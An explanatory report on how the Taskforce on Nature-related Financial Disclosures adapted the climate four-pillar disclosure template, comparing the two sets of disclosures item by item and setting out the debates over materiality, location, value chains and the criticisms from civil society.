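# The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures as a test of whether the four-pillar climate reporting template can be carried to other risks

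## What are the climate template and the nature taskforce?

The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) is an international group of business and finance executives that recommends what companies should report about their relationship with nature. It published its recommendations in September 2023. Most of their structure comes from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which in 2017 recommended that companies report on climate risk under four headings, known as the four pillars: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Because the TNFD adapted a climate template to nature, its history is a test of how well the template works for other risks. That history is relevant to anyone who wants frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report under the same headings.

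### The climate template

In April 2015 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB coordinates national financial authorities and international standard setters. Its chair, Mark Carney, who was also Governor of the Bank of England, announced the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) on 4 December 2015 at the Paris climate conference and put Michael Bloomberg in charge of it.

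The problem was a lack of information about companies' climate risks. Companies could already choose among many climate reporting schemes, and the FSB (2015) wanted them and the readers of their reports to agree on what a good disclosure looked like. In his letter presenting the final report, TCFD (2017), Bloomberg wrote that it was hard for investors to know which companies climate change threatened most, which had prepared best and which were acting. Estimates of the total exposure were also imprecise. The TCFD's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* cited a 2015 study that put between $4.2 trillion and $43 trillion of the world's manageable assets at risk by the end of the century.

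The FSB modelled the group on a panel it had set up in 2012 to improve what banks disclosed about their risks. Members came from the private sector, and the FSB (2016) balanced those who write disclosures with those who read them. The recommendations were voluntary and intended for readers with a financial stake. In a companion document on implementation, the TCFD described its remit as helping investors, lenders and insurers make better-informed decisions, and helping others see where carbon-related assets were concentrated in the financial system.

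The FSB's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) sets out what belongs under each pillar. An imaginary drinks company with a bottling plant on a drought-prone river shows the difference between them:

- Governance covers how the organisation oversees climate-related risks and opportunities. The company might report that a board committee reviews its drought exposure twice a year.
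- Strategy covers the actual and potential effects on the business and its financial planning. The company might report that it expects to move the plant by 2040 if rainfall keeps falling.
- Risk management covers the processes for identifying, assessing and managing the risks. The company might explain that plant managers score water shortage on the same scale they use for fire.
- Metrics and targets covers the numbers that the company steers by. It might publish its greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes and the year by which it means to halve them.

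The four pillars are divided into 11 recommended disclosures, the individual items that a report should contain. The pillars' headings would still make sense if "climate-related" were replaced with the name of almost any other risk. This makes them easy to copy, but it also means that copying them is little proof that the template works for other risks.

The nature taskforce began its work in October 2021. By 6 October that year, the TCFD (2021) counted more than 2,600 supporters in 89 countries and jurisdictions, including 1,069 financial institutions responsible for $194 trillion of assets. Supporters had pledged support for the recommendations in the climate template but had not necessarily reported against them.

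### The terms

The TNFD's *Recommendations of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* (2023) treats nature as the whole natural world, including people, across land, ocean, freshwater and atmosphere. Biodiversity is a narrower term for the variability among living organisms. Ecosystem services are what ecosystems contribute to human activity, such as timber, clean water or flood protection.

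A dependency is something a company needs from nature to function, as an almond grower needs bees. An impact is a change in the state of nature that a company causes or contributes to, and it may alter what nature can provide to people. Impacts can be positive or negative, and they can be cumulative, as when several factories each take a tolerable amount of water from a river but together take too much. A company can undermine its own dependencies this way, as each factory does by helping to deplete the river it draws from.

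ICAEW's *Nature disclosures ‘will become the norm’* (2023), from the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, classifies more than half of world economic output, around $58 trillion, as moderately or highly dependent on nature. This figure measures how much economic activity relies on nature, not how much anyone stands to lose.

Dependencies and impacts matter to investors because they create risks, and the TNFD reused the TCFD's vocabulary to describe those risks. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains in *TCFD Report Will Shape Future Expectations for Climate-Related Financial Disclosures* that the TCFD divided climate risk into two groups. Physical risk comes from sudden events or slow shifts in the climate, while transition risk comes from society's response to climate change, through changes in laws, technologies, markets and reputations.

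The TNFD defines physical and transition risks for nature in a similar way. A physical risk arises when nature degrades and an ecosystem service fails, whether abruptly, as when pests destroy a harvest, or gradually, as when pesticide pollution builds up. A transition risk arises when a company is out of step with efforts to protect or restore nature. The TNFD cites firms in sectors from agrochemicals to mining that neglected their impacts and then faced permit refusals, lawsuits, and damage to their credit ratings and market valuations. The FSB had originally asked the TCFD to consider liability as a third category. The TCFD classified it as a transition risk instead, and the TNFD did the same, while noting that some later work would treat it separately. The TNFD also names systemic risk, the risk that an entire ecosystem or financial system breaks down rather than one part of it.

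Information is material if a company ought to disclose it, and there are two tests for this. Under financial materiality, a company must report information that could influence investors' decisions. Under impact materiality, it must report significant effects on people or the environment, even if they don't affect the company. If a factory's waste kills the fish in a lake, but nobody fines the owner and no customer notices, the damage is material under the impact test but quite possibly not under the financial one.

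The TCFD wrote for investors and used the financial test. As a baseline, the TNFD recommends the version of the financial test used by the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes reporting standards for investors. Companies that want or need to go further may add the impact test.

### How the nature taskforce began

On 21 July 2020 the British and Swiss governments and ten financial institutions joined an effort to create a nature counterpart to the TCFD. The environmental group Global Canopy, the conservation group WWF, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the finance initiative of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP FI) coordinated the effort. The launch was planned for the first quarter of 2021, according to Global Canopy's announcement, *Financial institutions endorse UN-backed initiative to create a Task Force* (2020).

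An Informal Working Group planned the taskforce. It had 62 members when the partners presented it on 25 September 2020, according to UNEP FI's *Leading banks and companies join UK, French, Swiss and Peruvian governments* (2020). The members Global Canopy (2020) listed included the asset manager PIMCO, DBS Bank, BP, GlaxoSmithKline, KPMG and the World Bank. The three co-chairs came from the Green Finance Institute and the banks BNP Paribas and Banorte, according to the institute. By the end the group had 75 members: 49 companies and financial institutions, eight governments and regulatory bodies, and 18 think tanks and market consortia. They settled seven design principles before the taskforce first met. One committed the future framework to cover impacts and dependencies as well as risks and opportunities, so the largest departure from the climate template was already planned.

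Sources disagree about when the TNFD launched. Mondaq's *UN-Sponsored, Market-Led Task Force on Nature-Related Financial Disclosures to Officially Launch* (2021) gives 10 June 2021. The TNFD's timeline gives October 2021, and Emmanuel Macron, in a statement on the TNFD home page, says it launched in Paris that month. A chart in the status report, TNFD (2025), marks the launch at November 2021. The June and October dates probably refer to different events. The founding partners launched the initiative and published its proposed technical scope in June 2021, and the members of the taskforce started work in October. The chart may show November only because its axis starts in that month.

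The two task forces also had different origins. A public authority created the TCFD at the request of the G20. Two non-governmental organisations and two UN bodies started the nature project, which had no such mandate in 2020, as the French bank Natixis observed in *Towards a Task Force for Nature-related Financial Disclosures*. This difference narrowed in 2021, when the G20 included the TNFD in its Sustainable Finance Roadmap and asked for recommendations within two years.

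The taskforce had 40 members, all senior executives from companies, financial institutions and market intermediaries such as service providers. Their organisations managed more than $20 trillion in assets. Elizabeth Maruma Mrema and David Craig chaired the taskforce. Nineteen scientific bodies, conservation groups and standard setters took part as "knowledge partners", and over 1,200 organisations joined a consultative forum, but neither role included a seat on the taskforce.

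Governments and philanthropies provided most of the TNFD's money. The founders and funders it lists are the governments of Australia, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom; the four founding organisations; the Global Environment Facility; the Children's Investment Fund Foundation; and the Macdoch Foundation. The Green Finance Institute housed the secretariat. Consulting firms, business associations and scientific organisations gave it free advice and lent it staff.

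### Drafts, pilots and release

The TNFD developed its framework in public, using a method borrowed from software. It released four "beta" versions, in March, June and November 2022 and in March 2023, and revised each in response to comments. Only the fourth showed the whole framework. A formal consultation on that version ran from 30 March to 1 June 2023.

Pilot tests of the drafts ran from July 2022 to June 2023. More than 200 organisations took part, from multinational companies and banks to Indigenous-led enterprises, and industry associations and consulting firms led many of the programmes. Companies had told the planners early on that they did not know how to assess their relationship with nature, so the drafts included a method for doing so, called LEAP, as well as a list of disclosures. Over the two years the taskforce analysed more than 3,400 pieces of feedback from 68 countries.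 These counts are the TNFD's own, and they measure participation, which is weak evidence of how well the drafts worked for participants.

Campaign groups were unhappy with the process. Forests & Finance's *The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* collects objections from non-governmental organisations and rights holders, including an open letter of May 2023, and says the drafters largely ignored warnings they had received since the early days. The TNFD points to a year of dialogue with the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity and to consultations with civil society. Both accounts can be true, since a body can consult widely and still leave every decision to 40 executives. The text did change on at least one item. The March 2023 draft asked companies, under risk management, how they engaged affected stakeholders. The final version moved this to governance, where the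 board is accountable for it, and added the company's human rights policies.

The TNFD released its final recommendations, with 14 disclosures, on 18 September 2023, and presented them at the New York Stock Exchange that week. It also took its plan for promoting them from the TCFD. IAS Plus' *TNFD recommendations on nature-related issues published* (2023) reported that the taskforce would track voluntary adoption in annual status reports from 2024, as the TCFD had done. The first status report appeared in September 2025.

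### Why reuse the climate structure?

The TNFD followed the TCFD's template mainly to encourage uptake. In the summary of its last draft, the TNFD (2023) wrote that market participants had called consistency with the TCFD in approach, structure and language "essential to support early market adoption". Many companies had spent years learning to report on climate, and the taskforce wanted to build on those skills.

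A second consideration was that the ISSB's standards and the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive had both kept the four pillars, so a nature report with the same headings could be published alongside a climate report or merged with it. The TNFD also argued that companies should assess climate and nature together because climate change is one of five drivers of change in nature. It expected its recommendations to spread as the TCFD's had, through voluntary standards, government regulation and direct adoption by companies.

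Apart from the scientific point, these arguments explain why companies would find a familiar structure easier to accept, but they don't establish that it suits the subject. The TNFD itself stressed how different nature is from climate change, which is a global process in one shared atmosphere, while impacts and dependencies on nature belong to particular places and need local assessment. It therefore sorted the 11 climate disclosures into those it could carry over almost unchanged and those it had to adapt, and then asked what was missing.

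"The template carried over" can therefore mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others. A committee can reuse a heading in an afternoon. Five points keep the claims apart:

1. Headings: whether the four pillars can organise a report on the new risk.
2. Questions: whether the recommended disclosures under those headings still draw out the information that matters, and how many of them need changes or additions.
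3. Measurements: whether companies have metrics that mean the same thing from one report to the next, as a tonne of carbon dioxide does.
4. Uptake: whether companies publish reports, as distinct from promising to.
5. Use: whether investors, regulators or affected people can make better decisions with the reports in hand.

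## What did the TNFD copy, change and add?

In its 2023 recommendations, the TNFD claims to replicate the TCFD's four pillars and all 11 of its recommended disclosures, and to add three for nature. This is accurate as a list of topics, since every climate item has a nature counterpart under the same pillar, but the wording changed more than "replicate" suggests. Only three of the 11 disclosures changed little beyond replacing "climate-related" with "nature-related". The TNFD widened seven others and replaced one.

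### The two lists compared

The TNFD uses the term "nature-related issues" for dependencies, impacts, risks and opportunities ("all four issues" in the table). A company's value chain consists of its upstream suppliers and downstream customers.

| Item | TCFD (2017) | TNFD (2023) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance A | Board's oversight of risks and opportunities | Board's oversight of all four issues | Widened |
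| Governance B | Management's role in assessing and managing risks and opportunities | Management's role for all four issues | Widened |
| Governance C | None | Human rights policies and engagement with affected people, and who oversees them | New |
| Strategy A | Risks and opportunities over the short, medium and long term | All four issues over the same periods | Widened |
| Strategy B | Effect on businesses, strategy and financial planning | Effect of all four issues on these and on the value chain, plus any transition plans | Widened |
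| Strategy C | Resilience of the strategy under different scenarios, including one of 2°C or lower | Resilience of the strategy under different scenarios | Copied, without the temperature |
| Strategy D | None | Priority locations of assets and activities | New |
| Risk management A(i) | Processes for identifying and assessing risks | Processes for identifying, assessing and prioritising all four issues in direct operations | Widened |
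| Risk management A(ii) | No separate item | The same processes for the value chain | New |
| Risk management B | Processes for managing risks | Processes for managing all four issues | Widened |
| Risk management C | How these processes fit into overall risk management | The same, for nature-related risks | Copied |
| Metrics and targets A | Metrics for risks and opportunities | Metrics for material risks and opportunities | Copied |
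| Metrics and targets B | Greenhouse gas emissions and the related risks | Metrics for dependencies and impacts | Replaced |
| Metrics and targets C | Targets for risks and opportunities, and performance against them | Targets for all four issues, and performance against them | Widened |

The TNFD reaches 14 recommended disclosures by counting A(i) and A(ii) separately. It also renamed the third pillar "risk and impact management", the only change to the pillar headings.

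The two existing governance items needed little rethinking because they concern how a company runs itself. Under Governance A, the TNFD recommends that a company describe how often its board hears about nature, whether directors consider it when they review budgets and acquisitions, and whether it affects pay. The company might also report how many directors are competent in the subject. The same recommendations could cover cyber security with a few words changed.

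Metrics and targets B was the one item that the TNFD could not adapt just by changing an adjective. The TCFD used it to ask for a company's own greenhouse gas emissions (Scope 1), those from the energy it buys (Scope 2) and, where appropriate, those elsewhere in its value chain (Scope 3). Emissions are an impact in the TNFD's sense, because they are something a company does to the atmosphere. The TCFD therefore already had one item about a company's effect on the climate, although it otherwise asked mainly how climate change might affect the company. The TNFD extended that item to every material impact on nature and added dependencies, which meant giving up a measurement that all companies could express in the same unit.

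### From risks to their causes

The TNFD widened so many items because its planners committed early to covering dependencies and impacts. Risks and opportunities arise from dependencies and impacts, so the TNFD recommends that companies assess all four, whichever materiality test they use. Companies then report only what is material.

In December 2022 almost 200 governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which aims to halt and reverse nature loss by 2030. This strengthened the case for disclosing dependencies and impacts as well as risks and opportunities. Under the framework's Target 15, governments are to encourage and enable businesses to disclose their risks, dependencies and impacts on biodiversity. Disclosing only risks and opportunities would have covered just part of that.

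Strategy A shows how much work a small change of wording can create. The core of the item in each version is:

- Climate: "climate-related risks and opportunities the organization has identified"
- Nature: "nature-related dependencies, impacts, risks and opportunities the organisation has identified"

For its climate report, the imaginary drinks company with a plant on a drought-prone river can start from the threat. It describes how drought could interrupt production and when it expects this to happen. For a nature report that follows the TNFD's guidance, it has to work through several earlier steps:

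1. It describes the dependency: the river it relies on, the supply of clean water the river provides, and whatever is changing that supply, such as farms upstream or its own pumping.
2. It describes the impact: how much water the plant takes and what it discharges, how this changes the river, and which ecosystem services become less available as a result.
3. It says where each of these occurs, and whether in its own operations or in the value chain, for example on the farms that grow its sugar.
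4. It explains how the dependency and the impact are connected. If the plant's pumping is lowering the river, the company is helping to cause its own shortage.
5. It describes the risks and opportunities that follow, and classifies each risk as physical or transition.

A finance department could write much of the climate answer with a weather model and a production forecast, but for the nature answer it would also need someone who understands the river.

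The TNFD also changed the meaning of "opportunity". For the TCFD, an opportunity was a possible benefit to the company related to climate change. The TNFD defines a nature-related opportunity as an activity with positive outcomes for both the organisation and nature, and reducing harm to nature counts as a positive outcome. If the drinks company sells more bottled water because pollution has made the local supply undrinkable, the extra sales are not an opportunity in the TNFD's sense unless nature also benefits.

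Strategy B became more demanding in a similar way. The climate item covered the effect on the business, and the nature guidance also covers the company's response, which should follow a set order: avoid harm, reduce what can't be avoided, then restore and regenerate. A company with targets or a transition plan should explain how they align with the Global Biodiversity Framework.

In two places, the TNFD kept the climate template's focus on effects on the company and did not add the company's impacts on nature. Strategy C covers only whether the company's strategy can withstand risks and take opportunities, so a company can answer it without considering whether its own impacts would get worse in the scenarios it considers. Risk management C covers only how nature-related risks feed into the company's overall risk management.

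### The three new disclosures

The TNFD made all three additions because effects on nature depend on location. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a company emits it, so a climate report can give one total without naming the sites. But pumping a million litres of water may be harmless in one valley and do serious damage in the next. Strategy D therefore covers priority locations, and Governance C covers the company's dealings with the people who live in such places or depend on them.

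The TNFD gave the value chain its own item, Risk management A(ii), because many of the most important effects on nature happen outside a company's direct operations. A chocolate maker's factories may do little damage while its cocoa comes from farms on recently cleared forest. If one item covered both, the company could describe a careful review of its factories and appear to have covered its suppliers too. Separate items make it easier to notice when a company has left out its value chain.

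Under A(ii), the TNFD recommends that a company explain how it defines its value chain, which parts it examined and how it chose them. The company should also say which data came directly from suppliers or customers and which it estimated, and describe what prevents it from getting better data. These details matter because few companies can trace every ingredient to a field. But the item still concerns process, so a chocolate maker that has examined only a tenth of its cocoa can answer it fully by saying so.

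### Six requirements outside the pillars

The TNFD set six general requirements alongside the 14 disclosures. These add to the requirements in the ISSB's general standard, IFRS S1. The TNFD expects a company to apply all six if it publicly claims alignment with the TNFD's recommendations.

1. Materiality: the company states which materiality test it used and applies the same one to all its nature-related disclosures.
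2. Scope: it states which operations and which parts of the value chain it assessed and which it reported on, what it left out and why. It also lists which of the 14 disclosures it has made and any plans to extend them.
3. Location: it considers where its contact with nature occurs, and avoids combining figures from places with different natural conditions if this would hide something important.
4. Integration: it connects nature reporting to its other sustainability reporting, especially on climate, and identifies trade-offs. A hydroelectric dam, for instance, may cut emissions and block migrating fish.
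5. Time horizons: it says what it means by short, medium and long term, taking into account how long its assets will last.
6. Engagement: it describes how it consults Indigenous Peoples, local communities and other affected people about their concerns.

These requirements are separate from the pillars because each affects all four. If materiality belonged only to strategy, a company could use one test to choose which risks to describe and another to choose which numbers to publish, and readers couldn't match the numbers to the risks. Scope also affects all four. For example, a figure of 500 tonnes of pollution means little unless the reader knows whether it covers one factory or the entire supply chain.

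The scope requirement also lets organisations start small. The law firm Linklaters notes that they may choose the scope of their reporting as long as they explain the boundaries clearly. This makes the template easier to adopt, but the phrase "in line with the TNFD" becomes less informative. One company might use it for a report on its whole business and another for a report on a single division, and readers could tell the two apart only by checking the scope statement.

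Each of the three new disclosures overlaps with an item on this list. Location also appears in Strategy D, engagement in Governance C, and the value chain, which the list covers under scope, in Risk management A(ii). The TNFD placed each addition under one pillar but also needed a rule that applied across all four, because the matters that most distinguish nature from climate did not fit neatly under any single pillar.

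### Scenarios without a temperature

In a scenario analysis, a company imagines several futures and checks whether its strategy would work in each. The TCFD wanted companies to include at least one future in which warming stays at or below 2°C. A temperature limit is useful because scientists can convert it into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit. Modellers can then work out how quickly coal use must fall or what carbon price would be needed. A steelmaker in India and one in Germany can test their strategies against the same pathway.

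Nature has no direct equivalent of the global carbon budget. A river in Spain and a coral reef in Indonesia don't share a budget, and saving one does nothing for the other.

The TNFD instead built storylines around two uncertainties. One is how severely ecosystem services degrade, which determines physical risk. The other is how far the forces behind transition risk are aligned, that is, whether regulation, lawsuits, markets and consumer demand all push companies in the same direction. Crossing the two gives four storylines, whose names Linklaters lists in its guide. For the drinks company they might look like this:

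| | Moderate degradation | Severe degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Forces aligned | *Ahead of the game*: the river declines slowly while regulators, lenders and customers all press for lower water use. The plant has years to adapt. | *Go fast or go home*: the river is failing and everyone reacts at once. The authorities cut water permits at short notice, and slow companies close. |
| Forces not aligned | *Back of the list*: the river declines slowly and few people pay attention. A company that invests in saving water gets little reward for it. | *Sand in the gears*: the river is failing, but ministries and markets pull in different directions. Each user pumps what it can, and nobody can predict the rules. |

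The company then explains how its strategy might change in each case and what resources it has to make the change. It should also describe the storylines it used and the periods they cover. According to Linklaters, the TNFD accepts narrative scenarios and does not require quantitative ones, but it has been developing more advanced methods that include modelling.

Storylines can include local detail that a global pathway misses, and a company can start using them without a modelling team. But they are much harder for a reader to check. An investor can test whether a coal mine would still make money at the carbon price implied by a published climate pathway. With a storyline, the company decides how dry a river gets and how strict permits become, so it can choose assumptions under which its strategy survives. Two companies that both report resilience under the "sand in the gears" storyline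 may have assumed very different futures.

### The October 2026 update

The TNFD announced the first revision of its recommendations in October 2026, together with a new version of LEAP, its assessment method. According to *TNFD växer*, an article in the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling, the revision came out at the same time as a new count of organisations pledged to report. Holder (2026) covered that count on 15 October in *Over 830 firms and investors have now committed to disclosing nature risks*.

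Linklaters says the revision strengthens guidance on risk assessment, measuring nature, transition planning, financial institutions and environmental crime. Miljö & Utveckling also mentions invasive species. A discussion paper on environmental crime, such as illegal logging, had been open for comment on the TNFD's website in July 2026.

The structure appears to have stayed the same after the revision. Linklaters' guide, updated afterwards on 4 November 2026, still lists four pillars, six general requirements and 14 recommended disclosures. After three years of use, the TNFD seems to have decided that the guidance on how to make the disclosures needed the most improvement.

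The TNFD also borrowed from climate reporting for its November 2025 guidance on nature in transition plans, which set out how a business will change to meet environmental goals. It started from the Transition Plan Taskforce's disclosure framework for climate plans. According to Linklaters, the TNFD kept 16 of that framework's 19 disclosures and replaced climate-specific elements with metrics and targets for nature. Much as in the main recommendations, the TNFD could easily reuse questions about how a company plans and manages but had to replace the measurements.

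The TNFD itself may be slow to make further changes. It said it would finish its technical work by the third quarter of 2026 and then pause new guidance in order to support the ISSB.

### Did the pillars do real work?

There is some evidence that the pillar a disclosure falls under affects what a company reports. For example, the TNFD made a late decision to move engagement with affected people from risk management to governance. Under risk management, a company could have answered by describing a procedure run by site managers, but under governance it also has to explain how the board and senior management oversee that procedure.

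Readers can also follow one issue through a report, because the TNFD's guidance cross-references individual items across the pillars. The metrics a company publishes should correspond to the dependencies and impacts it described under Strategy A, at the locations it listed under Strategy D. If the drinks company names the river as a material dependency but gives no figure for water, the reader can see the gap. These links don't require pillars, since the TNFD could have written them into a plain list of 14 questions.

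Data on what companies report suggest that the headings have little influence by themselves. The Centre for Governance and Sustainability at the National University of Singapore, working with the luxury group Kering, examined reports from 700 companies, the 50 largest listed in each of 14 Asia-Pacific jurisdictions. The Business Times' *Fewer than a third of big Asia-Pacific companies use key nature disclosure* gives the results for several items:

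| Recommended disclosure | Share of companies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Governance C: human rights and engagement | 73% |
| Strategy B: effects on the business | 65% |
| Governance B: management's role | 64% |
| Strategy A: issues over the short, medium and long term | 18% |
| Strategy C: resilience under scenarios | 8% |

The highest and lowest figures for strategy are 57 percentage points apart, so an item's place in that pillar is little help in predicting whether companies will report it. Strategy B is also supposed to describe the effects of the issues identified under Strategy A, yet at least 47% of the companies reported on B without satisfying A. Some of these companies may have named their issues without dividing them into the three periods.

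The template probably deserves little credit for the high figure for Governance C (73%), one of the TNFD's additions. The Business Times reports that only 29% of the companies made disclosures aligned with the TNFD, so most of those that covered human rights and engagement did so without it. Large companies often have such policies for other reasons. The nature storylines are also unlikely to be the only reason for the low figure for scenarios (8%). Resilience was regularly among the least-reported items in the TCFD's own reviews of climate reports, and the TNFD may have inherited that weakness when it copied the question.

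The pillars clearly helped get the recommendations accepted. Sue Lloyd, vice chair of the ISSB, welcomed the final text in a statement on the TNFD's website and pointed to the TCFD architecture it shared with the ISSB's own standards. The ISSB's proposals of October 2026 draw heavily on the TNFD and cover location, engagement and scenario analysis, according to Legal 500's *Global Sustainability & ESG Insights* (2026). The shared headings made it easy to see where the new material would go, though they can't explain why the ISSB wanted it.

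The Taskforce on Inequality and Social-related Financial Disclosures has since extended the template to a third subject, people. It released a first draft in May 2026, which it describes as aligned with both the TCFD and the TNFD. S&P Global's *Sustainability Regulatory Tracker June 2026* (2026) explains that companies would report on impacts, dependencies, risks and opportunities related to people. The draft therefore adopts the TNFD's wider list of issues as well as its alignment with the climate template. The final version is due in 2027, so the draft is evidence that the template's questions can be rewritten for another subject, but not yet that companies can answer them.

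## Can a report written for investors cover harm to others?

A company could answer most of the TCFD's questions without thinking about its own effect on the climate, because one company's emissions barely change the droughts and storms it will face. But a company's effect on nature often changes the risks it faces. A fruit grower whose pesticides kill the local bees, for example, loses pollinators its own crop needs. An analyst who ignores what a company does to nature will therefore miss part of the risk to the company.

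This gave the TNFD a reason to ask about harm to others even in a report for investors. But that reason covers only harm that eventually costs the company money, and much of the argument over the TNFD was about harm that doesn't.

### How harm becomes a financial risk

Harm to nature can become a cost to the company that causes it in four main ways:

- Regulation: an authority refuses a permit, imposes a fine or restricts the use of land or water.
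- Litigation: people who suffer the harm go to court. Forests & Finance's *Joint NGO open letter to the TNFD* (2022) cites Cambodian farmers who compelled a bank to compensate them for a loan linked to land grabs and illegal forest clearing, so lenders face this risk too.
- Lost supply: the company damages something it needs, as the fruit grower does by killing bees.
- Reputation: customers, lenders or investors leave when they learn of the harm.

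Local opposition can trigger several of these at once. In May 2022, 28 campaign groups and networks signed Forests & Finance's *Letter on TNFD feedback* (2022). They argued that evictions and lost livelihoods provoke blockades and court cases, which often delay farming, energy and mining projects for long periods and sometimes close them permanently. On this view, even a report that serves only investors should cover human rights.

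Each route depends on a condition outside the company's report. A regulator has to act, a victim has to reach a court, the company has to need what it is destroying, or the public has to find out.

### Harm that costs the company nothing

Suppose a cement company quarries the only hill where a certain species of snail lives. The law doesn't protect the snail, so the company's permit is safe and nobody has grounds to sue. The company doesn't depend on the snail for its supplies, and its customers have never heard of the species. Quarrying the whole hill would therefore drive the snail extinct without causing the company any financial loss.

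The company should report the extinction under the impact test but can leave it out under the financial test. Even if it does, the TNFD would still expect it to list the quarry if the hill counts as ecologically sensitive, because priority locations include sensitive sites even where a company has found no material issue. Readers would then know where the quarry is, but not that the snail had gone extinct.

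Even a fine might not change this, since $50,000 would be 0.0025% of the company's sales. The four organisations behind the September 2022 letter argued that, under the draft at the time, a company fined for trading goods from illegally cleared forest would probably not have to mention it. They also said they knew of many cases in which a business risked helping to wipe out a species without facing a significant financial risk. They didn't say how many, but the snail example doesn't depend on unusual circumstances.

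The financial test is least informative where the law is weakest. A spill that costs a company $100 million in a country with strict courts will appear in its report, but the same spill in a country without them may not. A frontier AI developer could leave out harm to people who have no claim against it for the same reason. "Risky Business", an article in *Conservation Letters*, criticised the TNFD for relying on companies to guess when future rules might make harm expensive, according to a summary in BankTrack's *Two months ago 62 organizations and 3 Goldman Environmental Prize winners*. BankTrack, which campaigns on bank finance, adds that businesses often lobby against those rules. A company that expects its lobbying to succeed has reason to rate the risk as low.

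The test also leaves much to the company's judgement. The signatories of the May 2022 letter expected an ethical firm to treat any harm to nature as a business risk, and thought a firm already complicit in abuses would be less likely to do so. If they are right, the most careful companies will disclose the most harm.

Some investors can lose money when one company harms another. A pension fund may own shares in both a chemical plant and the fish farm downstream, so pollution that costs the plant nothing can still cost the fund money. The September 2022 letter included this argument. But the plant can still leave the fish farm's losses out of its report, because the ISSB's test concerns the prospects of the company that writes the report.

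### The company chooses the test

According to the campaigners' letters, the early drafts required a company to assess its impacts on nature but let it report only those that might affect it financially. The TNFD justified this by pointing to the ISSB, whose own proposal was still a draft. In their September letter, the campaigners objected that the TNFD had never consulted on the choice.

By its fourth draft, in March 2023, the TNFD was promising "adaptability" on materiality, to suit the preferences and legal duties of companies and the readers of their reports. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis' *Taskforce on Nature-Related Financial Disclosures Publishes Final Framework for Reporting* explains that, under the final text, a company uses its own regulator's definition of materiality if there is one. Otherwise, it uses the ISSB baseline and may add the impact test.

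Linklaters' *TNFD publishes final recommendations for nature related risk management* notes that, for the impact test, the TNFD recommends the definition used by the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI). The GRI writes standards for reporting an organisation's effects on the economy, the environment and people. Using both tests is called double materiality.

IPE, a magazine for pension investors, calls the TNFD "materiality agnostic". That slightly overstates the TNFD's neutrality, because a company ends up with the financial test if its regulator has no rule and the company does nothing extra.

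Target 15 of the Global Biodiversity Framework covers impacts as well as risks, and the TNFD describes its recommendations as fully aligned with that target. But it also advises that companies seeking to align with the target "will want to consider" adding the impact test. A company can therefore follow the TNFD's baseline and still leave out impacts that Target 15 covers. Forests & Finance called a similar claim the TNFD made in October 2024 misleading at best, and the TNFD's wording supports that criticism.

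### What the critics wanted

The TNFD wrote for investors, while campaigners wanted reports that would help a village find out which company was buying from the plantation next door, which bank was financing it and whether their claims were true. Many of the campaigners' objections follow from this difference.

They objected to who was making the decisions on the taskforce. The September 2022 letter named HSBC, Rabobank, BNP Paribas, Bank of America and BlackRock as members with links to deforestation or fossil fuels, and warned against letting corporations write "the template of future law". Two months earlier, according to Forests & Finance, a TNFD co-chair had said that reporting should eventually become mandatory. When asked about this at the launch of the final text, the TNFD's executive director, Tony Goldner, left the decision to governments, according to Portfolio Adviser's *TNFD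 releases final recommendations*. He thought it "entirely possible" that some would make the recommendations mandatory, as they had with the TCFD's. The concern remains, because those governments would start from a text that companies had approved. But not all the members favoured the narrower test. BNP Paribas told Bloomberg in October 2022 that it was "all for" double materiality in the TNFD.

The groups also objected to the consultation. Much of the discussion took place in the TNFD's forum, and organisations had to sign a statement of support for the TNFD's mission to join, which was awkward for critics. The TNFD later published more than 60 comment letters, but Forests & Finance found that almost two-thirds of the letters on the fourth draft stayed private.

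The groups asked companies to publish a grievance list of the outstanding allegations, lawsuits and complaints against them. They reasoned that a company writes its own policies and promises, while complaints come from people who can see what it does. Rainforest Action Network's *Comments provided to the TNFD on version 3* (2023) cited the Brazilian mining company Vale, which ranked fifth in a 2022 benchmark on nature even though its 2019 disaster had killed hundreds of people. Better Society's *“Profound concern” at TNFD greenwashing* reports similar demands from nearly 50 organisations in October 2022. They warned that a company could present itself as a champion of biodiversity while secretly lobbying against environmental laws.

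Indigenous organisations also objected to the word "stakeholder", which covers anyone with an interest in a company, including its shareholders. A rights holder has a legal claim, for example to ancestral land. The International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity (IIFB), which represents Indigenous Peoples in the UN biodiversity negotiations, wanted the framework to name rights holders explicitly. IIFB (2023) also argued that businesses should respect Indigenous rights as a minimum standard. Rainforest Action Network made a related point about "engagement", which can mean anything from sending out a survey to holding a dialogue, and which a company can do while still violating a community's rights.

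The TNFD replied mainly by describing its consultations. TNFD (2023), a discussion paper on the social side of the framework, welcomed the feedback, summarised it in an annex and pointed to the TNFD's dialogue with Indigenous representatives, which had begun in early 2022. BankTrack, one of the TNFD's critics, says that to the best of its knowledge nobody answered the open letter of 31 May 2023, signed by 62 organisations and networks and three winners of the Goldman Environmental Prize. The TNFD told the magazine *Environmental Finance* that civil society had shaped its thinking. BankTrack complains that the TNFD defended its process without addressing the substance of the criticism.

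The final text did address some of the substance:

| Request | Final text, September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Report harm to nature even if it costs the company nothing | Optional, unless the company's regulator requires it |
| Include human rights in a main disclosure | Accepted, in Governance C |
| Publish a list of all complaints | Partly accepted: complaints under one international procedure |
| Disclose lobbying | Accepted, as a summary |
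| Disclose sites and suppliers' locations | Partly accepted: priority locations, with the value chain "where possible" |
| Treat Indigenous Peoples as rights holders | Partly accepted: named separately, but alongside "other stakeholders" |

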